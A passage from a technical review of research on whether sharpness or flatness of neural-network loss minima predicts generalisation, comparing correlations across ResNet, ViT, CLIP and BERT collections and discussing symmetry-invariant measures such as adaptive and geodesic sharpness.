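| ViT, CIFAR-10 | under 200 | 48 | ±0.09 | −0.68 to −0.04 | −0.63 to +0.08 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k only | 56 | 12 | ±0.18 | −0.55 to +0.46 | −0.60 to +0.43 |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 54 | 12 | ±0.18 | −0.49 to −0.02 | −0.53 to +0.11 |
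| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | 12 | ±0.16 | −0.21 to +0.20 | −0.67 to +0.26 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | 12 | ±0.19 | −0.37 to +0.05 | −0.58 to +0.24 |

With 456 values, about 23 would pass their thresholds even if sharpness and error were unrelated everywhere. Dividing the 5% error rate by 456 is a simple correction that raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.9. The threshold is then a correlation of roughly ±0.18 for 200 networks, ±0.31 for the CLIP models, ±0.36 for the ImageNet ViTs and ±0.38 for the BERT models. This correction is too strict, because neighbouring radii give nearly the same ranking and the tests overlap, but it helps separate values that are hard to attribute to chance from those that are only suggestive.

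The networks in a grid are also less independent than the formula assumes. The 56 ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k come from 28 long training runs, with the network from each run fine-tuned at two learning rates. If the two resulting networks were nearly identical, the 5% threshold would be about ±0.26 instead of ±0.18. The largest values in the collection, −0.55 and +0.46, would still fall outside that range.

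Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a τ beyond ±0.5 as reasonably strong. All of the 456 values that meet this standard are negative.

### The same measure on ResNets and vision transformers

For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, standard worst-case sharpness with the ℓ∞ norm has a τ of 0.29 or 0.30 at all four radii, about six standard errors from zero. The sharper network of a pair has the higher test error about 65% of the time. For the ViTs, τ is −0.61 for the same measure at the smallest radius, where the sharper network has the higher error in only about 20% of pairs. The correlation weakens to −0.46, −0.25 and −0.16 as the radius grows. The last value is significant at the 5% level only if more than about 70 ViTs met the limit on training error.

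These figures use radii from 0.0005 to 0.004 for the ResNets and radii 50 times smaller, from 0.00001 to 0.00008, for the ViTs. The correlation for ViTs moves towards zero as the radius grows, so the difference in sign might come only from the difference in radius.

Adaptive worst-case sharpness with normalised logits is a better test because Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it at three radii for both architectures. At radii of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, τ is +0.30, +0.29 and +0.21 for the ResNets and −0.22, −0.29 and −0.39 for the ViTs. The sign therefore differs between the architectures even when the dataset, definition and radius are the same.

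The negative result for ViTs does not depend on the choice of measure either. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the overall correlation for these networks as close to zero, but the correlation with test error is negative for all 48 variants of the sharpness measure, with a median of −0.30. For the ResNets, the sign depends on the variant, with 27 positive correlations and 21 negative.

Testing on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C changes the correlation little for either architecture. For standard worst-case sharpness with the ℓ∞ norm, the correlation is between +0.23 and +0.24 for the ResNets and between −0.63 and −0.22 for the ViTs.

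The reversal may not be due to attention or any other part of the ViT's design, because the two architectures were trained with different ranges of learning rates and the limit on training error removed a different share of networks from each. The limit may also have changed the mix of training settings in each collection, since a network trained with strong augmentation and a poor learning rate is less likely to fit its training data.

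The ResNet results also conflict with the earlier evidence for adaptive sharpness. Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive scaling greatly raised τ in WideResNets on CIFAR-10. In the ResNet-18s, all 16 values of τ for standard sharpness are positive, while 14 of the 16 for adaptive sharpness without logit normalisation are negative. Unlike Kwon and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied augmentation and mixup. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, the correlation is strongly positive.

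### Pretraining data

The two collections of ImageNet ViTs have the same architecture and hyperparameter grid. Sharpness is measured on the same training images for both, and error on the same test sets. The only planned difference is whether the networks were first trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k.

For the ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, three of the 12 variants of sharpness have a τ with ImageNet test error above 0.18, and five have one below −0.18. For the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, τ is negative for all 12 variants but below −0.18 for only four.

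Logit-normalised worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.001 has no clear correlation with test error in the ImageNet-1k collection (τ = +0.09), but a clearly negative one in the ImageNet-21k collection (τ = −0.49). Average-case sharpness without normalisation at ρ = 0.05 shows the opposite pattern, with τ = −0.55 for ImageNet-1k and −0.02 for ImageNet-21k. No variant has a significant τ of the same sign in both collections. Average-case sharpness with normalised logits at ρ = 0.2 has a significant τ in both, but it is positive for ImageNet-1k (+0.42) and negative for ImageNet-21k (−0.25).

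The value of −0.25 is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it would not be significant after the correction for 456 tests. The other contrasts are more secure. For example, the correlation for normalised average-case sharpness at ρ = 0.05 falls by 0.57, from +0.46 to −0.11, and each value has a standard error of about 0.09. A measure that ranks networks well after one kind of pretraining may therefore be useless after another, even when nothing else in the training setup changes.

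Comparing networks across the two collections also gives a negative result. The ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalise better, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their worst-case sharpness was significantly higher and their average-case sharpness with normalised logits was about the same or higher. Someone choosing by low sharpness alone would therefore pick the smaller pretraining dataset or have no preference.

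### Test set

Sharpness depends only on the weights and the training data. Testing the same networks on a second set of images leaves their sharpness unchanged, so any change in τ must come from a change in how the networks rank by error.

The fine-tuned CLIP models show how large that change can be. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and four OOD test sets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

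For adaptive worst-case sharpness without logit normalisation, at ρ = 0.002, τ is +0.20 on ImageNet and +0.08 on ImageNet-V2, but −0.18 on ImageNet-Sketch, −0.51 on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and −0.58 on ImageNet-A. The sharper model of a pair has the higher error about 60% of the time on ImageNet, but only 21% of the time on ImageNet-A. In at least 39% of pairs, therefore, the model that is better on ImageNet is worse on ImageNet-A. No measure computed from the weights and training data alone could have a high τ with error on both test sets.

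The evidence for the positive correlation in this reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the negative one. The value of +0.20 on ImageNet is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which would be significant in a single planned test but not in one picked from a long list. The 12 variants of sharpness give values between −0.21 and +0.20 on ImageNet, of which three are significantly positive at the 5% level and two significantly negative. Sharpness may therefore have no general correlation with generalisation on ImageNet, in which case there is no reversal. The value of −0.58 on ImageNet-A is about seven standard errors from zero, and 11 of the 12 variants have a negative τ on each of the four OOD sets.

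The main exception is average-case sharpness with normalised logits at its largest radius, which has a τ of +0.26 on ImageNet-R and +0.23 on ImageNet-A. Both correlations pass the 5% threshold but not the stricter one.

Only the CLIP models seem to show such a large difference between test sets. For the ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, unnormalised worst-case sharpness at the same radius gives correlations of −0.42 on ImageNet, −0.41 on ImageNet-A, −0.45 on ObjectNet, and −0.27 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP models, by contrast, started with features learned from a much larger dataset. Fine-tuning can damage these features, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate links this damage to sharpness.

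### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

The models in the BERT collection were all fine-tuned with the same training settings. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training data, MNLI, come from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The corpus has 433,000 pairs of sentences from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Crowdworkers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that could be either (neutral).

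A model can do well on MNLI without understanding sentence structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, identified three shortcuts that usually give the correct label, and built a test set called HANS to detect them:

- Lexical overlap assumes that a premise entails any sentence made up of its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
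- The subsequence shortcut assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail it.
- The constituent shortcut assumes that a premise entails any complete clause within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. HANS has 10,000 examples for each shortcut, generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues used only this half. They call the three resulting test sets HANS-L, HANS-S and HANS-C, after the shortcuts' initials. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

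The models come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied. All 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on new MNLI examples. On HANS examples where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was 1% to 14% for the subsequence shortcut and 3% to 24% for the constituent shortcut. On the simplest lexical overlap examples, where subject and object change places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

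Andriushchenko and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of these models. On MNLI, the six variants of worst-case sharpness have a τ between −0.11 and +0.05, none of them distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that sharpness is uninformative, because the models differ little in MNLI accuracy. On average, two of the models disagree on about 7% of the 9,815 test examples. With that much disagreement, chance variation in the test set can shift the difference between their accuracies by about a quarter of a percentage point, while accuracies across all 100 models span only 1.2 points. Some of the ranking by MNLI error is therefore noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

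HANS-L is a more informative test because the models differ so much on it. Worst-case sharpness still does poorly there, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.09, only one of which passes the 5% threshold. Across MNLI and the three HANS sets, three of the 24 worst-case correlations narrowly pass the threshold, and all three are negative.

Average-case sharpness, by contrast, has a τ between −0.37 and −0.34 on MNLI at the two smaller radii, and without logit normalisation its τ reaches −0.58 on HANS-L at ρ = 0.2. The HANS-L value is almost six standard errors from zero, and the sharper model has the lower error in about 79% of pairs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness cannot usefully distinguish the BERT models, which is true of the worst-case measure they feature but understates the average-case correlations. However, these correlations depend on the radius, and at ρ =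 0.4 the same measure has a τ of −0.16 on HANS-L and +0.04 on MNLI, neither of them significant.

The sign also differs between kinds of error. Normalised average-case sharpness at ρ = 0.2 has a τ of −0.37 on MNLI, −0.48 on HANS-L and +0.24 on HANS-C. The positive value is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily occur by chance among the 48 values for BERT, so it is uncertain whether flatter models are better at avoiding the constituent shortcut. The negative correlation on HANS-L is much less likely to be due to chance. Differences in learning rate, augmentation or weight decay can't explain it, because all 50 models used the same settings for these.

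### Logit normalisation and radius

In the comparisons so far, the networks or the test data differed. The sign of the correlation can also reverse when only the definition of sharpness changes.

For the 56 ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, the τ between average-case sharpness at ρ = 0.05 and test error is −0.55 without logit normalisation and +0.46 with it. Both values are at least five standard errors from zero. The two calculations use the same networks and test errors, so normalisation must reverse the order of sharpness in at least half of all pairs of networks. Normalisation also changes the sign of τ for OOD test error, from −0.40 to +0.38 on ImageNet-R and from −0.57 to +0.31 on ImageNet-A.

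Normalisation has such a large effect because unnormalised sharpness depends partly on how confident a network is. ImageNet classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Once a network classifies an example correctly, it can reduce this loss further by making its logits larger. For example, a model with one weight w and one training example, on which its loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), classifies the example correctly whenever w is positive. Changing w by up to 10% can raise the loss by 0.026 when w = 2 but by only 0.00008 when w = 10. This difference remains even though adaptive scaling allows the larger weight a proportionally larger change, because the loss curve is much flatter at w = 10.

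Two ViTs can therefore differ in unnormalised sharpness because one is more confident on the training data. Logit normalisation removes this difference. If that confidence is related to generalisation, normalisation may also remove useful information, so the sign of the correlation after normalisation is not necessarily correct.

Changing the radius ρ can also reverse the sign. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, adaptive worst-case sharpness without normalisation has a τ of −0.36 at ρ = 0.001, −0.05 at 0.002, +0.25 at 0.004 and +0.26 at 0.008. With normalisation, τ falls from +0.30 at the smallest radius to −0.04 at the largest. If the analysis kept all 200 ResNets, every value in these two series except −0.05 and −0.04 is distinguishable from zero.

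The effect of normalising the logits therefore depends on the radius. At ρ = 0.001, normalisation changes the correlation from negative to positive (−0.36 to +0.30). At ρ = 0.004 it makes almost no difference (+0.25 to +0.21), and at ρ = 0.008 it removes a positive correlation (+0.26 to −0.04). Reporting only one of these radii would misrepresent the effect of normalisation.

In other collections, a larger radius weakens the correlation without clearly reversing it. For the ImageNet-1k ViTs, the correlation for unnormalised average-case sharpness is −0.55 at ρ = 0.05, −0.44 at 0.1 and +0.13 at 0.2, but the last value is within the range expected by chance.

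### The flattest networks

Most of these correlations are evidence against the strong hypothesis that sharpness and error are highly correlated, but the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalise well could still hold.

For the ImageNet-1k ViTs, the networks that are flattest by worst-case sharpness without normalisation tend to have the highest test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues identify average-case sharpness with normalised logits as the only measure for this collection under which low sharpness indicates low error on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. On each of the other four test sets, some of the flattest networks have high error even under this measure.

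Among the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the flattest networks generalise best under two of the 48 variants. One is adaptive worst-case sharpness with the ℓ2 norm and normalised logits, at its smallest radius. The other uses the ℓ∞ norm without normalisation, at its largest radius. Under both, other networks that are almost as flat have much higher error. For the ViTs on CIFAR-10, the flattest network is not the best under any variant.

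## The view that sharpness is measured in the wrong coordinates

Many different sets of weights can make a network compute the same function. They all have the same test error, but their sharpness can differ a hundredfold or more. Some researchers therefore suspect that flatness matters for generalisation, and that the weak and negative correlations come from how people measure it. If they are right, a measure that gives equivalent networks the same value should correlate more strongly with error, and the sign of the correlation should stop changing from one collection of networks to the next.

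### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, based their argument on networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input z into max(z, 0). For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). In a network without biases, multiplying every weight in one layer by α and dividing every weight in the next by α therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input.

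The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x). Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, and the Hessian there is

H = [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

with eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². At the weights (1, 1) the largest eigenvalue is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. Both networks compute ReLU(x), but the second is 50 times as sharp. The trace gives the same two numbers, so average-case sharpness has the same problem at a small radius.

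In larger networks, the rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Dinh and colleagues used this to prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. With more layers, many eigenvalues can grow at once, so counting the sharp directions does not solve the problem either.

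Worst-case sharpness at a fixed radius ρ fails for a simpler reason. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm equals ρ and the second is enlarged to compensate, a perturbation of size ρ can set the whole first layer to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, and its loss is high. Another measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within some tolerance, is infinite for every minimum. Dinh and colleagues found no such problem with a variant by Keskar and colleagues that searches for the worst perturbation only within a random subspace.

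These proofs show that sharp minima with low test error exist, but not that training finds them. If training picked at random among the rescaled versions of a network that compute the same function, the differences in scale would only add noise to sharpness and pull τ towards zero. For τ to become negative, the networks with lower error would need scalings that make them look sharper. Weight decay can have this effect. In the WideResNets of Kwon and colleagues, τ for weight decay was negative, and it became positive when sharpness was measured with adaptive scaling.

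### Why adaptive sharpness is unaffected

Let c be a list of positive factors, one per weight, such that multiplying each weight by its factor never changes the loss: L(c ⊙ v) = L(v) for all weights v, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The adaptive worst-case sharpness of the rescaled network is

max L(c ⊙ w + δ) − L(c ⊙ w), over all δ with ‖δ ⊘ |c ⊙ w|‖ ≤ ρ

Substituting δ = c ⊙ δ′ cancels the factors in the constraint, which becomes ‖δ′ ⊘ |w|‖ ≤ ρ. The perturbed loss becomes L(c ⊙ (w + δ′)), which equals L(w + δ′). The rescaled network therefore has the same adaptive sharpness as the original. In the two-weight example, every entry of the rescaled Hessian H̃ is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so its largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

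The choice of coordinates also affects training. Kwon and colleagues ran SAM on the loss |w₁·ReLU(w₂) − 0.04|. SAM pushes the weights toward the balanced pair (0.2, 0.2), although every other positive pair with product 0.04 has the same loss. Starting from (0.3, 0.033) with a radius of 0.05, it did not reach a minimum. Their adaptive version of SAM converged from both starting points they tried.

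*Minimum sharpness* (2021) also removes the ambiguity, by taking the smallest Hessian trace among all rescalings of the network. In the two-weight example, w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1), so every equivalent network gets the value 2.

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which rescalings occur in modern architectures. In a ResNet, multiplying a convolution by a positive factor has no effect if it is followed by batch normalisation, which standardises its inputs. A ViT can be rescaled in a similar way between its normalisation and linear layers, and between the two linear layers of each block. The second rescaling only approximately preserves the network's output, because ViTs use a smooth variant of the ReLU. Adaptive sharpness accounts for all of these rescalings.

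However, Andriushchenko and colleagues used only adaptive measures on the ImageNet, CLIP and BERT models, so the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described cannot explain the negative correlations among those models.

### Confidence and the scale of the logits

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits, so a more confident classifier can look flatter than a less confident one with the same predictions. The size of the effect depends on the margin m, which for two classes is the correct class's logit minus the other's. The curvature of the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is s(1 − s), with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For a classifier with a single weight and an input of 1, the margin equals the weight, and adaptive sharpness is proportional to this curvature times m².

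| Margin | Curvature | Curvature × squared margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

Tripling the weight from 2 to 6 leaves every predicted class unchanged but cuts ordinary curvature by a factor of more than 40 and adaptive curvature by a factor of nearly five. Adaptive curvature peaks at a margin of about 2.4, so below that margin extra confidence makes a classifier look sharper. Networks that fit their training data closely have mostly passed the peak.

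*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that, under the cross-entropy loss, solutions with low loss and large weights should have a small Hessian. An L2 penalty keeps the weights small, so it should lead to sharper solutions even when it improves generalisation. Granziol found this pattern in logistic regression, fully connected networks, simple convolutional networks and two kinds of residual network, on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

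Label smoothing and mixup can also keep the logits small. Suppose label smoothing keeps one network's margins near 2 and gives it a test error of 4%, while a similar network trained without it reaches margins of 6 and an error of 5%. The network with the lower error then has an adaptive curvature of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for the other. If many pairs in a collection follow this pattern, τ is negative, whether or not flatness affects error.

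This mechanism may help explain why adaptive sharpness did so much better for Kwon and colleagues than for Andriushchenko and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues trained all their networks with a label smoothing of 0.1. With ten classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 4.5, so the loss would not keep falling as the logits grew. Andriushchenko and colleagues used mixup for only half of their ResNets, which probably made confidence vary more.

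Logit normalisation tests this explanation directly, and the results are mixed. It changed the correlation from negative to positive for the ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, as expected under this explanation. But for the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and for those trained on CIFAR-10, worst-case sharpness with normalised logits was still negatively correlated with test error, so differences in overall confidence can't be the reason for those correlations.

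Normalisation also limits how confident the network can be. With ten classes, the normalised logit of the correct class can exceed the others by at most 3.33, which corresponds to a probability of 76%. A minimum of the ordinary training loss is therefore not necessarily a minimum of the normalised loss. When it is not, worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures the gradient of the normalised loss instead of its curvature.

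### The symmetries of attention

Transformers have a further freedom that adaptive sharpness does not cover. An attention head uses a query matrix Q and a key matrix K to decide how much weight each part of the input gets. The two matrices affect the result only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace Q with QA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ, because

(QA⁻¹)(KAᵀ)ᵀ = QA⁻¹AKᵀ = QKᵀ

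If A is diagonal, this only rescales the columns of Q and K, and adaptive sharpness stays the same. Other choices of A mix the columns. When Q and K each have 64 columns, A has 4,096 entries, of which only the 64 on the diagonal correspond to rescalings. The value and output matrices, which produce and combine a head's outputs, have the same symmetry.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Let Q and K each be a single row, (q₁, q₂) and (k₁, k₂), with loss ½(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ − 1)². At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is 2(q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂²). This eigenvalue is 2 for Q = (1, 0) and K = (1, 0), 1 after both rows are rotated by 45 degrees, and 362 for Q = (10, 9) and K = (1, −1), although the product QKᵀ is 1 in all three cases. Dinh and colleagues' objection to ordinary sharpness therefore also applies to adaptive sharpness in transformers.

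da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that these symmetries are why adaptive sharpness gives inconsistent results for transformers. They calculate that in a layer with one full-size attention head, half of the weights are redundant. The share is smaller in practice because most transformers divide each layer into several smaller heads. With 12 heads, as in the CLIP and BERT models they tested, it is about one in 24 of the attention weights.

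### Geodesic sharpness

To remove the ambiguity, da Silva and colleagues redefine both the size of a perturbation and the path it takes. Their construction is easiest to follow in the two-weight example.

The first step is to treat each set of equivalent weights as a single point. The curve w₁w₂ = 1 becomes one point, and the curve w₁w₂ = 1.2 becomes another. Mathematicians call the resulting space a quotient space.

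Next they need a metric, a rule for the length of a small change (ξ₁, ξ₂), that gives equivalent changes the same length. One such rule is

‖ξ‖² = ξ₁²/w₁² + ξ₂²/w₂²

Moving from (1, 1) by (0.1, 0.1) is equivalent to moving from (10, 0.1) by (1, 0.01), and both changes have a squared length of 0.02. For the query and key matrices, they use two different metrics, which they label "inv" and "mix":

- inv: ‖ξ‖² = tr( (QᵀQ)⁻¹ξ_Qᵀξ_Q + (KᵀK)⁻¹ξ_Kᵀξ_K )
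- mix: ‖ξ‖² = tr( KᵀK ξ_Qᵀξ_Q + QᵀQ ξ_Kᵀξ_K )

The inv metric measures a change in Q relative to Q, and likewise for K. The mix metric measures each change by how much it alters the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q and K with an equivalent pair, meaning one with the same product, changes neither measurement.

Some perturbations move the weights along a curve of equivalent networks. For example, a step of (1, −0.01) from (10, 0.1) changes the product w₁w₂ only from 1 to 0.99. Da Silva and colleagues exclude this movement by allowing only perturbations at right angles to the curve, as measured by the metric. In the example, these perturbations change both weights by the same proportion.

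The permitted perturbations then follow geodesics, which are the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space. Under the metric above, a geodesic that starts by changing both weights at the rate B reaches (w₁eᴮ, w₂eᴮ) after one unit of time, whereas a straight line would reach (w₁(1 + B), w₂(1 + B)). There is no known formula for the geodesics of the attention matrices, so they use an approximation:

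end point ≈ w + ξ − ½Γ(ξ, ξ)

Γ describes how the metric changes from place to place. In the two-weight example, the approximation gives w₁(1 + B + ½B²) for the first weight, which matches the exponential up to second order.

Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss at the end of any permitted path whose starting velocity has length at most ρ. At ρ = 0.1, it is 0.0115 for the two-weight network, both at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Replacing the curved paths with straight lines under the same metric gives adaptive sharpness with the ℓ2 norm, which is 0.0107 here. For networks whose only symmetry is rescaling, adaptive sharpness is therefore a first-order approximation of geodesic sharpness. In a full transformer, da Silva and colleagues use the new metrics for the attention matrices and keep the adaptive rule for all other weights.

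### Results on diagonal networks, CLIP and BERT

Da Silva and colleagues compared geodesic sharpness with adaptive worst-case sharpness in three collections of models. The first has 50 diagonal linear networks, which multiply two weight vectors entry by entry and use the result for linear regression. The second has the same 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined. The third has 35 of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI.

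The table gives τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap. For the diagonal networks, the gap is the test loss, since training continued until the training loss was close to zero. As elsewhere, a positive τ means sharper networks generalise worse.

| Collection | Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic, inv | Geodesic, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | 50 | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
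| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 35 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correction strengthened the correlation in all three collections, but its sign still differed among them. The sharper network of a pair has the smaller gap about 85% of the time among the CLIP models, but the larger gap 64% to 69% of the time among the BERT models. Neglected symmetries may therefore explain why adaptive sharpness did not correlate with the gap among the BERT models, but they can't explain why sharper CLIP models have smaller gaps. If they had caused that negative correlation, correcting for them should have weakened it.

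The evidence for the positive sign is weaker than the evidence for the negative one. With 35 models, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so the BERT values are 2.4 and 3.2 standard errors from zero, while the CLIP values are almost nine. The BERT gaps span about 0.6 percentage points, so chance variation in the test set could affect their order. The result for the inv metric also depends on a small constant that da Silva and colleagues add to QᵀQ and KᵀK to keep the calculation stable. They tried four values of the constant and got τ between 0.21 and 0.28. Their main results report the highest τ, and the lowest is not significant at the 5% level.

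They also removed the two parts of the correction in turn for the BERT models:

| Version | τ, inv metric | τ, mix metric |
|---|---|---|
| Full geodesic sharpness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Without curved paths | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Without the new measure of length | −0.15 | 0.01 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the new measure of length. The curved paths, the more elaborate part of the construction, add less, especially under the inv metric.

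The negative correlation among the CLIP models is hard to interpret despite its size. For the same 72 models, Andriushchenko and colleagues found correlations between −0.21 and +0.20 with ImageNet test error, so even the adaptive value of −0.41 lies outside their range. The two studies used different norms and different outcomes, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

Using the gap matters because these models differ widely in how closely they fit the training images, with gaps from about 4 to 20 percentage points. A model trained for longer may have both a larger gap and more confident logits, which would make it look flatter. Geodesic sharpness does not correct for this, because it removes only symmetries that leave the loss unchanged, and scaling the logits changes the loss. Some of the −0.7 correlation could therefore reflect how closely the models fit their training data.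 Repeating the measurement with normalised logits and test error as the outcome would help to settle this.

Da Silva and colleagues describe the opposite signs as surprising. They argue that geodesic sharpness did not create the disagreement, since adaptive sharpness already had a negative correlation among the diagonal networks. Where adaptive sharpness had a clear correlation, geodesic sharpness had a stronger one of the same sign. They suspect that the data explain the sign, and propose studying the symmetries of the data together with those of the weights. They say that until someone can explain the sign, geodesic sharpness will be of limited use for predicting generalisation and for designing training methods.

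### The choice of metric

Removing the symmetries still leaves a choice of metric. Dinh and colleagues argue that a change of variables can alter curvature even when it has nothing to do with symmetry. Suppose the loss has minima at w = 1 and w = 10, each with a curvature of 1. If one writes w = v² and measures curvature in v, the curvature is 4 at the first minimum and 40 at the second. The functions and their errors are unchanged, but one minimum now looks ten times as sharp as the other. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness is not evidence about generalisation unless one also specifies and justifies the coordinates.

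The inv and mix metrics gave similar results for the CLIP models and correlations of the same sign for the BERT models, so the choice of metric may matter less in practice than in theory. But these are only two of many possible metrics, and da Silva and colleagues chose them partly for their simplicity.

A more principled choice is the standard metric of information geometry, which is based on the Fisher information. It measures a change in the weights by how much it alters the network's output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness with this metric and proves that the result is the same for any two sets of weights related by a smooth change that preserves the function. In networks with symmetries, however, some changes to the weights do not alter the output. As Dinh and colleagues noted, such a metric gives these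 changes a length of zero, which complicates any calculation that divides by length.

Computing these measures can also be impractical. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) considered Information Geometric Sharpness, a measure proposed by Jang and colleagues in 2022, but left it out because it took too much computation for the networks in the study. The paper instead used the Fisher–Rao norm, a quantity from information geometry that is easier to compute but is unaffected by reparametrisation only in architectures that meet certain assumptions.

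Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, shows theoretically how flatness on a quotient space could lead to good generalisation. The paper defines quotient flatness, F, as the trace of the Hessian on that space, so a large F means a sharp minimum. With squared loss and a network that fits every training example exactly, F equals the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its position on the quotient space.

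The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a network whose output is insensitive to those weights is also insensitive to small changes in the input. A small F therefore means that the output changes slowly around each training example. If most new examples lie close to training examples, and the correct answer also changes slowly, the network will do well on them. Miyagawa's bound on the expected squared error is

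2νε²(cF + ℓ²) + 4M²δ

Here all but a fraction δ of new examples lie within distance ε of some training example, and ν measures how unevenly those new examples are spread among the training examples. The correct answer changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and M bounds the size of the outputs. The constant c depends on the first layer and the training inputs. The proof also assumes the network is linear within each neighbourhood.

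Another theorem shows that F is at most 2B/η at any solution where stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable. Stable here means that one step does not, on average, enlarge a small deviation from the solution. Stable solutions therefore have low F when the batch is small and the learning rate is large.

Miyagawa tested the generalisation bound on two-layer ReLU networks with 25 training examples in four dimensions. All 28 networks that fitted their data were well below the bound. This confirms the theorem in a small case but does not show that F ranks networks correctly. The theory does not cover cross-entropy loss, under which the formula for F is no longer exact. Miyagawa also acknowledges that the link between flatness and generalisation is difficult to reproduce in deep networks.

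### Shifts of the output layer

Classifiers have one more symmetry, and even some measures designed to be invariant are not invariant to it. The output layer has one row of weights per class. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined how this affects relative flatness, the measure that Petzka and colleagues introduced. For the output layer with weights W, features h and class probabilities p, the exact measure for one example is

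κ = ‖h‖² · tr( Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W )

Some later studies replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

The exact measure, κ, does not change when all rows shift by the same amount, but the upper bound, B, does. With two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and weights 1 and −1, the margin is 2 and both κ and B equal 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but raises B to 42. The shift also changes adaptive sharpness, because that measure allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. Here, the trace of the rescaled Hessian rises from 0.21 to 21. Logit normalisation does not prevent this kind of change.

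To fix this, Opazo subtracts the average row from every row before computing B, which gives the lowest value of B among all the shifted versions. The corrected B is invariant to these shifts but still inaccurate. In small transformers trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times κ.

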